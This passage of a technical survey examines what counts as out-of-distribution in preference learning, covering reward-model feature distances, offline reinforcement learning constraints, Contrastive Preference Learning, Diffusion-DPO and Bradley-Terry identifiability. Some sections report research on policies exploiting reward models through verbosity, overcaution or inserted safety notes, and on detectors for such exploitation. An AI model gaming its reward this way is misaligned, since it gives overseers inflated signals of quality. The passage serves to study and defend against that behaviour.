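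If the embedding comes from the model being trained, distances can also change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that a policy's internal vectors for the same prompt and response differed significantly between training steps. A response could therefore become out-of-distribution even if neither the response nor the dataset changed. Freezing the embedding network prevents this.

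Even with a perfect measure of distance between meanings, a reward model's scores could still change sharply over small distances. *reWordBench* (2025) changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that preserved the meaning or the correct ranking, and accuracy sometimes fell well below that of random guessing. In the bound, this corresponds to a large L̂, the slope of the reward model. Training the models to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust, including to other kinds of change.

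### Outliers in a reward model's features

Some researchers measure distance inside the reward model, whose features should at least reflect what labellers care about. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They then measure how far a response's feature vector s lies from those of the SFT model's responses:

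D(s) = √((s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)),

where m is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the SFT responses' features. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to its usual variation. If two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 in the first feature and 5 in the second.

Miao and colleagues assume the features are roughly Gaussian and flag a response if fewer than 1% of SFT responses should lie as far out. With two features, the cutoff is a distance of 3.03. They tested the method with four language models and 15 datasets, using GPT-4 to identify responses that exploited the reward model, for instance by being verbose or overcautious. These responses lay much farther out than normal ones. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distance did not separate the two groups clearly. When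 the features came from a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation.

They also used the distance as a training penalty in place of the KL penalty. When they trained Llama2-7B this way, GPT-4 preferred its answers on 57.0% of a helpfulness test and the KL version's on 13.0%, with ties on the rest. On a harmlessness test, the figures were 30.0% and 24.2%. So the distance is useful, but it measures departure from π_ref, not from the preference data. A response that labellers judged can still be an outlier by this measure, and a very good new kind of answer could be one too.

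Unfamiliar kinds of manipulation are harder to detect. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tuned detectors on responses with inserted safety warnings or endorsements, then tested them on inserted notes with different wording. Detectors that used the reward model's raw features stayed close to chance. Those that first used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the features into many rarely active components, still did much better.

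A response can be close to the average of a dataset but far from every response in it, a problem that measuring distance from the nearest response avoids. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer left around an obstacle, at −1, and half steer right, at +1. The average action is 0, which means driving straight into the obstacle. That action has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but the nearest recorded action is 1 away.

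A small study suggests that closeness to an average is also a poor indicator of whether a reward model is reliable. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, then trained it further against three reward models. With higher β, responses lay closer to the average features of the reward model's training data, yet the three reward models disagreed more and the measure of reward exploitation rose from 31.1 to 145.8. But three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and β also set the strength of a penalty in the later training. The paper's diagram of the mechanism also contradicts its measurements by showing high-β responses as farther from the data.

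### Robot actions and offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded experience without new trials, have dealt with continuous actions for years. The robot's state corresponds to the prompt, and its action to the response. A Q-function estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a state. Training repeatedly selects the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to select actions whose value the Q-function overestimates, and these are often unlike anything in the data.

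Mao and colleagues sort the remedies by what they forbid. Three of the remedies define what counts as an out-of-distribution action, while the density constraint limits only the policy as a whole.

| Constraint | Actions it excludes | Examples | Main cost, according to Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Those not recorded in that state | IQL | No use of better actions near the recorded ones |
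| Support | Those where the data distribution's density is at most ε | BCQ, BEAR, SPOT | Needs an accurate model of the data distribution |
| Neighbourhood | Those farther than ε from every action recorded in that state | ANQ | A larger radius allows larger errors |
| Density | None individually; the policy must stay close to the data distribution | TD3+BC, CQL | The policy can't be much better than the data |

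Among early methods, BCQ fits a model to the recorded actions, draws candidates from it and takes the one with the highest Q-value. BEAR, like the later SPOT, uses a model of the data to restrict the policy directly. A support constraint restricts the policy much less than a density constraint does. In the earlier three-response table, a policy within a KL divergence of 0.1 of the sampler could give response C at most about 8% of the time. A support constraint with a threshold below 1% would let the policy always give C, if C had the highest Q-value.

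With continuous actions, though, the threshold ε applies to a probability density. An action outside what these researchers call "support" is therefore out-of-distribution in the "improbable" sense from the finite case, and whether it falls outside depends on the coordinates used to describe actions.

Later methods replaced the density with a distance. DOGE, from *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022), trains a network to predict a distance to the dataset, because searching a large dataset for the nearest point is slow. The ideal output is a weighted combination of the distances to all training points. With equal weights, this doesn't solve the obstacle problem, because steering left, steering right and driving straight all have an average distance of 1 from the recorded actions.

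ANQ, the method of Mao and colleagues, uses the nearest recorded action instead. It also varies the radius around each recorded action according to the action's advantage A, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. The radius is ε e^(−αA), where α is a positive constant. With α at 1, an advantage of −1 gives a radius of 2.7ε, and an advantage of 1 gives 0.37ε. The aim is for the policy to search widely around bad actions and stay close to good ones. Whether an action counts as out-of-distribution therefore depends on the quality of the recorded actions near it as well as on their distance.

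Mao and colleagues support the method with a bound on how much a network's Q-value can change within the radius. The bound contains √ε, so making the radius 100 times smaller may make the bound only 10 times smaller. It also applies only to the learned Q-function, so a smooth estimate can still be wrong if the true value changes abruptly, for example when a gripper touches an object. In tests on simulated walking and maze navigation, ANQ achieved state-of-the-art results, and it performed well with noisy or scarce data. These tests measure reward, so they don't show how often the trained policy left the neighbourhoods.

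Distance can also be used without a threshold. Geo-IQL, from *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), subtracts λ times the distance to the nearest recorded state and action from the estimated value. The analysis assumes that the true and learned values have Lipschitz constants L* and L̂, and that the estimate is off by at most ε on the data. If λ is at least L* + L̂, the penalised value exceeds the true value by at most ε everywhere. The paper justifies both Lipschitz assumptions by the structure of neural networks, but this supports only the assumption about the learned value, because the true value isn't a neural network.

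### Contrastive Preference Learning

Those methods need recorded rewards. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, train robot policies on comparisons between short recordings of behaviour. They assume that people prefer the recording whose actions are closer to optimal. For each recording, add up the logarithms of the policy's probability densities for its actions, with later steps discounted, and multiply by a constant α. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the results for the preferred and the rejected recording, the loss is

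−log σ(S⁺ − λS⁻).

The basic method has λ = 1. DPO is the special case of the framework where the recordings are one step long and start in the same state, and densities are measured relative to π_ref.

Hejna and colleagues call actions out-of-distribution if they are absent from the dataset. This is the unseen sense. In their example there are three actions, and the first two are compared with each other and win equally often. Policies that give the three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 then have the same basic loss, 0.693 per comparison if α is 1. If λ is set below 1, raising the probability of both compared actions now lowers the loss. At λ = 0.5, the policy that avoids the unseen action has a loss of 0.88, and the other has a loss of 1.43.

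In continuous spaces this protection is weaker. Take one joint of a robot, a policy that picks its position from a Gaussian with a fixed spread, and one comparison in which a position of 0.3 beat 0.7. The logarithm of a Gaussian density falls with the squared distance from its centre c, so minimising the loss means maximising

λ(c − 0.7)² − (c − 0.3)².

For λ below 1, the best centre is 0.3 − 0.4λ/(1 − λ).

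| λ | Best centre | Distance from the nearest seen position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | −3.30 | 3.60 |
| 1 | none (moves away without limit) | unlimited |

Without the regulariser, a single comparison pushes the policy infinitely far in the direction from the rejected action to the chosen one. The regulariser keeps the distance finite, but the policy can still end up far outside the data. Disagreement among labellers also keeps the distance finite. For example, if 80% of them prefer 0.3, α is 1 and the Gaussian's standard deviation is 0.1, the basic loss is lowest when the Gaussian is centred at 0.47.

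Hejna and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, if two comparisons have the same basic loss, the one whose actions are more probable has the lower regularised loss. This result ranks comparisons under one policy, so it doesn't show that the best policy stays near the data.

Their main test used six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, with recordings from policies that succeeded about half the time. With one comparison for every two recordings and direct readings of the robot's state, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With camera images instead, it did about as well as P-IQL, which learns a reward first. They also used 100 or 500 human preferences on simulated walking (Walker) and hopping (Hopper):

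| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | Contrastive Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

The results are mixed. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the Walker score was poor because the person who labelled those data followed preset rules. First training the policy to imitate the data helped on some tasks and hurt on others, so staying close to the data isn't always an advantage.

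The basic loss also depends on the coordinates used for the actions, because it uses densities without dividing them by a reference density. A variant in the same paper removes this dependence by dividing by the density of a policy fitted to the data. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this variant to learn policies that are meant to be safe as well as preferred.

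### Images and Diffusion-DPO

Pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look to people. If a 32-by-32-pixel image of alternating black and white columns is shifted sideways by one column, every pixel changes from one extreme to the other. The shifted image is as far from the original as any image can be, although most people would hardly notice the change.

Image generators are usually diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many steps. DPO needs the density of the finished image, which is impractical to compute, so it can't be applied directly. Diffusion-DPO, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) credits to Wallace and colleagues (2024), instead treats the whole sequence of steps as the response. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that the method replaces the loss for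 the sequence with an upper bound computed from single steps.

In practice, training adds noise to the preferred and the rejected image and asks both the trained model and the reference model to predict that noise. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss as −log σ(−kΔ), where k is a positive factor that includes β, and

Δ = (trained error − reference error on the preferred image) − (trained error − reference error on the rejected image).

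Suppose the reference model's error is 0.10 on both images and k is 100. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.09 and leaves the other unchanged, Δ is −0.01 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. If the errors instead rise to 0.12 on the preferred image and 0.13 on the rejected one, Δ and the loss are the same as in the first case. The model is now worse at both images, so it may give more probability to other images, much as DPO can move probability away from both compared responses.

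Diffusion-DPO does not explicitly define an out-of-distribution image. Its only safeguard is a comparison with the reference model on noisy copies of images in the dataset. During generation, the model works from its own half-finished images, which may look different from those copies. D3PO, a closely related method, instead uses noisy images from the model's own generation process, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). The question of what counts as out-of-distribution therefore applies to every step of generation as well as to the finished image.

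Other successors changed the form of the data or the objective. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists Diffusion-KTO, which learns from judgements of single images instead of pairs, and DSPO, which adjusts the direction in which the model removes noise so that it matches human preferences.

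## Reward differences that the data leave undetermined

A limit on the reward's slope lets us draw conclusions about a response from data on its neighbours. Other assumptions about the reward sometimes let us use data on much more distant responses. We can ask whether the data and our assumptions together determine how two responses compare, instead of measuring distances.

Let F be the set of reward functions that we consider possible, and let L(r) be the total of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the preference dataset. The confidence set R contains every function in F whose loss is within η of the lowest loss in F. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, define

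U(x, y, y′) = sup |(r₁(x, y) − r₁(x, y′)) − (r₂(x, y) − r₂(x, y′))|,

where r₁ and r₂ range over R. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of these gaps exceeds. A comparison is out-of-distribution if U is greater than a chosen threshold t, which means that two reward functions fit the data about equally well but disagree on the comparison by more than t. The definition works in the same way for finite and continuous spaces, because it needs no probabilities of single responses.

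Setting η to 1.92 gives the usual 95% confidence interval for a single reward difference. If labellers chose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the differences within this tolerance run from 0.92 to 1.90, so U is 0.98. If they compared A and B only once and chose A, any difference above −1.76 is within the tolerance and U is infinite, so a pair can be out-of-distribution even when it is in the dataset.

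The definition classifies comparisons, so classifying a single response requires a baseline, such as another response or the average reward under π_ref. The definition resembles a test that *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) credits to Russo and Van Roy (2013). In that test, a new point is independent of earlier points if two functions have similar values at all the earlier points but quite different values at the new one.

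### Seen responses with no link between them

Suppose labellers compare y₁ with y₂ and y₃ with y₄ an unlimited number of times, and prefer y₁ and y₃ 80% of the time. A tabular reward, which has a free value for each response, must then put y₁ 1.39 above y₂ and y₃ 1.39 above y₄. But we can add any constant c to the rewards of both y₃ and y₄ without changing the fit. With a uniform reference policy and β at 1, the best policies for three values of c are:

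| c | y₁ (preferred) | y₂ (rejected) | y₃ (preferred) | y₄ (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

All three policies have the same DPO loss and give only seen responses. In the bottom row, the rejected y₄ is five times as probable as the preferred y₁, and the data don't determine whether that is right. Tabular DPO training would end in the middle row, because each comparison raises one logit as much as it lowers another. That outcome comes from the starting point, not from evidence that the two pairs are equally good. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* found bad minimisers of the DPO loss in this same setting, where the pairs have no response in common. Kim and colleagues say this problem affects only tabular policies without constraints.

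We can draw the responses to a prompt as points and connect any two that labellers have compared. Bong and Rinaldo (2021) explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if this comparison graph falls into separate parts, we cannot rank a response in one part against a response in another, however much data we have. If the graph is connected, a path of comparisons links any two responses, and their reward difference is the sum of the differences along the path. An unseen response is a point without connections, so with a tabular reward, every comparison involving it is out-of-distribution.

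Reward differences are estimated less precisely over a long path of comparisons than over a short one. Suppose the responses form a chain in which labellers have compared each neighbouring pair 100 times, with nearly even results. The standard error of the reward difference is then about 0.2 for neighbours, but 1.0 for two responses 25 steps apart, because the variances of the steps add.

### Identification and finite estimates

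If the comparison graph is connected, the labellers' true preference probabilities would determine every reward difference. But the maximum likelihood estimate, the reward with the lowest loss on the recorded choices, may still not be finite. For example, if the only recorded comparison is one that A wins against B, the loss keeps falling as the difference between their rewards grows, so no finite difference minimizes it.

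Zermelo (1929) and Ford (1957) found that a unique finite estimate exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, some response in the first group has beaten some response in the second. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition using arrows from winners to losers. The estimate exists if and only if we can follow the arrows from every response to every other.

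| Recorded results | Is the graph connected? | Is there a unique finite estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| A beat B and C beat D, each in 8 of 10 comparisons | No | No, because the gap between the pairs is free |
| A beat B once and B beat C once | Yes | No, because the differences grow without limit |
| A beat B and B beat C, each in 8 of 10 comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, once each | Yes | Yes, with all three rewards equal |

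If one labeller ranks several responses and we split the ranking into pairs, the comparison graph is connected, but the top response never loses, so a tabular reward has no finite estimate.

*Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) uses a simple sufficient condition for the data to determine the reward differences, which is that the graph is connected and each response in every compared pair has won at least once. Repeated labels make those wins more likely. If labellers prefer one response 80% of the time, the chance that the other never wins falls from 33% after five labels to 1.2% after 20.

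Bong and Rinaldo give a condition that applies before labellers have made any choices. Each connection between two responses is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one of them wins, so a comparison with odds of 99 to 1 counts 4% as much as an even one. If the weighted graph is well enough connected, the probability that no finite estimate exists is at most 2/√d, where d is the number of responses. The bound is 2% for 10,000 responses but 100% for four, so it is of little use for a prompt with only a few responses.

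A finite estimate may also come from adjusting the data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) changes the recorded wins so that a unique estimate always exists. Suppose, for example, that we add a tenth of a win in each direction between every two responses in the table's top row. The estimate then gives A and C equal rewards, although no labeller has compared A or B with C or D. The disagreement U, computed from the original data, would still be infinite for A and C.

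Data can still be useful when some finite estimates don't exist. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use a graph-based procedure to analyse such data completely.

### Three responses on a line

In continuous spaces, a tabular reward leaves almost everything undetermined, so the other functions in F matter more. Suppose responses are points on a line, including 0, 1 and 2, and labellers have compared only 0 and 1, an unlimited number of times. They chose 1 in 73% of comparisons, so r(1) − r(0) = 1. We can set r(0) to 0 and r(1) to 1, and ask what the data imply about r(2).

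A linear reward rises by 1 per unit, so r(2) is 2 and the disagreement is zero. With a tabular reward, r(2) can be any number, so the disagreement is infinite.

A Gaussian process gives an answer between these two. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly Gaussian. A common choice gives the rewards at two points a distance h apart a covariance proportional to k(h) = exp(−h²/(2ℓ²)). The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the reward can change direction. Suppose that, before we see any data, the difference between the rewards of neighbouring points has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between r(2) − r(1) and r(1) − r(0) is then

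c = (2k(1) − k(2) − 1) / (2 − 2k(1)).

Once we know that r(1) − r(0) is 1, r(2) has mean 1 + c and variance 1 − c².

| Assumption about the reward | Estimate of r(2) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular, no limits | none | any number |
| Gaussian process, ℓ close to 0 | 0.50 | −1.20 to 2.20 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | 1.10 | −0.85 to 3.05 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 3 | 1.84 | 0.79 to 2.90 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 10 | 1.99 | 1.65 to 2.32 |
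| Linear | 2.00 | 2.00 only |

For the Gaussian processes, the range is the central 95% of the distribution, which replaces the confidence set in the definition. With a threshold t of 1, the comparison between 2 and 0 is in-distribution only for ℓ = 10 and the linear reward. When ℓ is close to 0, the rewards at different points are independent, and the estimate is halfway between the rewards of the two seen responses, as is the reward that tabular DPO in effect gives an unseen response.

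Even when the reward is linear, finite data leave some uncertainty about it. After 100 comparisons, the standard error of r(1) − r(0) is about 0.23. Because the reward is linear, this error grows in proportion to the response's distance from 0, so it is twice as large for r(2) − r(0) and 10 times as large for r(10) − r(0).

The distance-based definition is closely related to choosing F to be the set of functions with Lipschitz constant L. If L is 1.5, r(2) can differ from r(1) by at most 1.5, so it lies between −0.5 and 2.5.

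### Uncertainty in terms of features

The linear case extends to rewards that depend on many features of a response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a known vector of d features and θ is the vector of their unknown weights. For a language model, the features usually come from a pretrained network with its last layer removed. The set of possible responses may be infinite.

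A comparison between two responses provides information only about the difference between their feature vectors. Write z_i for this difference in the i-th of n comparisons, and define

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The matrix Σ records how much the compared responses differed in each direction. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true θ lies in an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses often differed and wide where they rarely did. If we use this ellipsoid as the confidence set, the disagreement for a new comparison with feature difference z is

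U = 2f √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

where the radius f shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If Σ has no inverse, Zhu and colleagues add a small positive number λ to its diagonal.

Suppose the two features are detail and politeness. In 99 of 100 comparisons, the responses differ only by one unit of detail, and in the remaining one only by one unit of politeness. The square root is then about 1 for a new pair that differs by one unit of detail, but 10 for one that differs by one unit of politeness. If instead the more detailed response is always more polite by as many units, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The disagreement is then infinite for a pair in which one response is more detailed and the other more polite, even if each response appears in the dataset.

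This measure resembles the Mahalanobis distance that Miao and colleagues use to detect reward exploitation, but it depends on differences within labelled pairs rather than on how the SFT model's responses vary. If the SFT model's responses vary widely in politeness but labellers only ever compared equally polite ones, the Mahalanobis distance can be small for a very polite response even though the preference data don't determine the value of politeness.

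A tabular reward is a special case with one feature per response. Σ is then the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. If the graph is connected, Σ determines the rewards up to a constant added to all of them, which has no effect on comparisons.

The same idea limits how many comparisons in a row can be out-of-distribution. *A Short Note on the Relationship of Information Gain and Eluder Dimension* (2021) notes that Russo and Van Roy's concept reduces to linear dependence when the tolerance is zero. So if labels reveal reward differences exactly, 16 well-chosen comparisons determine a linear reward with 16 features, however many responses there are. A tabular reward for 100 responses takes 99 comparisons, and one for a continuous space would take infinitely many.

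### Pessimism about undetermined rewards

For each policy, Zhu and colleagues find the lowest expected reward under any θ in the confidence set. They then choose the policy for which this value is highest. This method is pessimistic because uncertainty about a policy's reward counts against that policy.

Suppose A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and C beat B in their only comparison. Maximum likelihood puts A's reward 0.41 above B's, but its estimate for C grows without limit, so a policy that maximizes estimated reward always chooses C. With η at 1.92, the lowest plausible reward relative to B is 0.01 for A and −1.76 for C, so a pessimistic policy would choose A.

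Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure can persist with more data. They construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that maximizes the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every dataset size n > 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Their general bound for the pessimistic policy requires only single-policy coverage, measured here in terms of features.

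The method also needs a baseline. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so comparisons between them provide information only about the second feature. Without a baseline, the uncertainty about either response's reward can be arbitrarily large, because it includes uncertainty about the first feature, which both share. Subtracting the second response's features from both solves this. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline.

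The uncertainty measure can also guide data collection. One proposal is that a learner who can request new labels should do so for the pair with the largest zᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹z, where I is the identity matrix.

### Reaching good responses outside the data

If the features determine an unseen response's reward, shifting probability to that response can be correct. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses whose features, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), are evenly spaced on a line. The data compare only the first two. The paper gives the reward weights as 10 and 1, which would make the first response the best, but its conclusion requires 1 and 10. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, so the unseen third response is the best.

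With a uniform reference policy, β at 1 and unlimited comparisons, the results are:

| Policy | First response (seen) | Second response (seen) | Third response (unseen, best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| DPO with shared features | 0.0001 | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| Tabular DPO | 0.010 | 0.896 | 0.094 |

With shared features, both compared responses lose probability and almost all of it goes to an unseen response. This is the best outcome in this example, even though critics of DPO warn about it. The tabular policy keeps more probability on seen responses but earns less reward.

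Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses. Both DPO and a reinforcement-learning method raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the preferred responses in the data became less probable. In a tabular version with 500 responses, DPO raised the average probability of the 250 unseen ones. The earlier argument about tabular policies shows that this can't happen if training starts from a uniform policy and uses plain gradient descent, so the simulation must have departed from at least one of those conditions.

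Shared parameters can also make a policy generalize badly, as in the earlier example where training on "very good" over "very bad" made "good good" the most probable response. The disagreement definition distinguishes this case from Song and colleagues' example. If a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' weights, the training comparison determines the weight of "good" minus the weight of "bad". Whether "good good" beats "very good" depends on the weight of "good" minus the weight of "very", which the data don't determine. The comparison between "good good" and "very good" is therefore out-of-distribution, and training produced a preference only because the weight of "very" stayed at its initial value. In Song and colleagues' example, the data do determine the third response's reward, because that response differs from the second in the same direction as the second differs from the first.

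Song and colleagues check coverage by asking whether the features of the seen responses span the feature space. This check is not sufficient for comparison data. If the two compared responses have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), their features span the space, but the data determine only the difference between the two weights. The data don't determine the reward of a response with features (1, 1) relative to either of them.

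### Coverage of features

Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how features vary around their average. For a policy π, let V(π) be the covariance matrix of its responses' features, averaged over prompts. The coverage of a policy π′ by a sampler π is the smallest C for which

V(π′) ⪯ C V(π),

which means that in no direction do the features vary more than C times as much under π′ as under π. In the three-point example, suppose the position is the only feature and the sampler gives 0 and 1 half the time each.

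| Policy | Largest density ratio | Feature-level coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1, half the time each | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, half the time each | infinite | 1 |
| 0 and 2, half the time each | infinite | 4 |
| 2 in 99% of cases, otherwise 1 | infinite | 0.04 |

Unlike the density ratios used earlier to measure coverage, the coefficient can stay finite when the policy gives responses that the sampler never produces. But it doesn't measure shifts in the average features. The policy in the bottom row almost always gives an unseen response, yet its coefficient is very low because its responses hardly vary. To find out how well we know its reward relative to the sampler's, we would need the uncertainty for the difference between their average features.

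Kim and colleagues also choose which responses to compare so that the largest uncertainty is as small as possible. If the feature can take any value between 0 and 1, the best design draws half the responses at 0 and half at 1. The largest squared distance from the average, divided by the variance, is then 1. For a sampler that picks values evenly across the range, it is 3, so that sampler needs roughly three times as many comparisons for the same worst-case precision.

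Their method trains in two rounds, drawing half of each round's data from this design and half from the current policy. They prove the number of comparisons it needs doesn't depend on the initial policy's coverage. But it has to compute a design for every prompt, and it assumes the reward is linear in known features.

### Disagreement within the wrong class

The main objection to the definition is that its result depends on F. Even when disagreement is low, all the functions in F may be wrong. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 are amplitudes of a tone. A reward that fits the data and is linear in amplitude gives r(2) = 2, while one that is linear in power, the square of amplitude, gives r(2) = 4. Each class has zero disagreement, but the two classes give different values of r(2). If F contains every reward of the form ay + by², the data require only that a + b = 1, so r(2) = 2 + 2b can be any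 number.

More data don't solve this problem. In the earlier example from Gopalan and colleagues, the second response is the best. With unlimited data, a one-parameter policy gives it a probability of 9% if nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and 51% if nearly all are between the first and second. In both cases only one function in the class fits best, so the disagreement is zero. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that even global coverage doesn't ensure that DPO finds the best policy.

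There may also be no reward function that describes the labellers, as in the earlier example where they prefer A to B, B to C and A to C 73% of the time each. If the data contain no comparison between A and C, the disagreement for that pair is again zero, but the Bradley–Terry prediction of 88% is wrong.

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of error with what they call triangle-curl. For three responses, they add the log-odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. The sum is zero for any Bradley–Terry model, but here it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. They average the square of this sum over random triples. Estimating the average requires comparisons between all three pairs in a triple, which many datasets lack.

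One reply to the objection is that the other definitions also depend on assumptions, such as the coordinates for densities or the measure of distance. Calling every unseen response out-of-distribution amounts to assuming a tabular reward. In the three-point example, what we know about r(2) depends on what we assume about the reward, so a definition that gave the same answer under every assumption would be misleading. Anyone who claims that a comparison is out-of-distribution should therefore state F, η and t. We can then test the assumptions by collecting labels for comparisons on which plausible classes disagree, such as 2 against 1 in the example with amplitude and power.

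### Approximations for large networks

F is hard to specify for a large network. If F contains every function the network can represent, functions that fit the data can assign almost any reward to an unseen response, so nearly every new comparison is out-of-distribution. A useful F would contain only functions that training is likely to produce, but nobody has an exact description of those.

Freezing the network's features makes the class linear, but the theoretical confidence set may still be too wide. The radius in Zhu and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with the largest reward that the assumptions allow. With 4,000 features, 10,000 comparisons and rewards between −5 and 5, the radius is about 95 if we set an unspecified constant in the bound to 1. For a typical pair in the dataset, the bound then allows errors of about 6,000 in either direction, although rewards in this range can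 differ by at most 10. In practice, developers would have to choose a smaller radius, for example by checking predictions on held-out comparisons. Zhu and colleagues say their method may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they point to heuristics from offline reinforcement learning and to penalties that keep the policy near its starting point.

A common approximation replaces the supremum with the spread of predictions across an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same data from different starting points or with different settings. In the three-point example, this spread reflects how varied the models were at the start. If each model is tabular and starts with every reward at zero, gradient descent leaves r(2) at zero in all of them, so the spread there is zero even though the data don't determine r(2). If the initial rewards are independent Gaussian draws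 with a standard deviation of 0.71, the trained models vary exactly as much as the Gaussian process with ℓ close to 0. A large spread is good evidence that a comparison is undetermined, but a small one may only mean that the models are too similar.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* trains the policy pessimistically, to do well under the worst plausible model in a family of reward models. The paper shows that this amounts to adding a KL penalty to a simpler objective. The method performed about as well as earlier ones on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO and IPO on biased data. This supports pessimism, but the experiments don't test whether the family contains every plausible reward.

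There is also some evidence that connections between comparisons matter for real data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained four linear reward models on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them on the same UltraFeedback examples. A measure of how well the training comparisons connected to the test distribution helped explain differences in accuracy that the size of the learned reward differences did not explain. Four training sets are too few to establish a general relationship, and the test labels came from another reward model instead of people. But the experiment shows that researchers can compute such a measure on real preference data once they have fixed the features.
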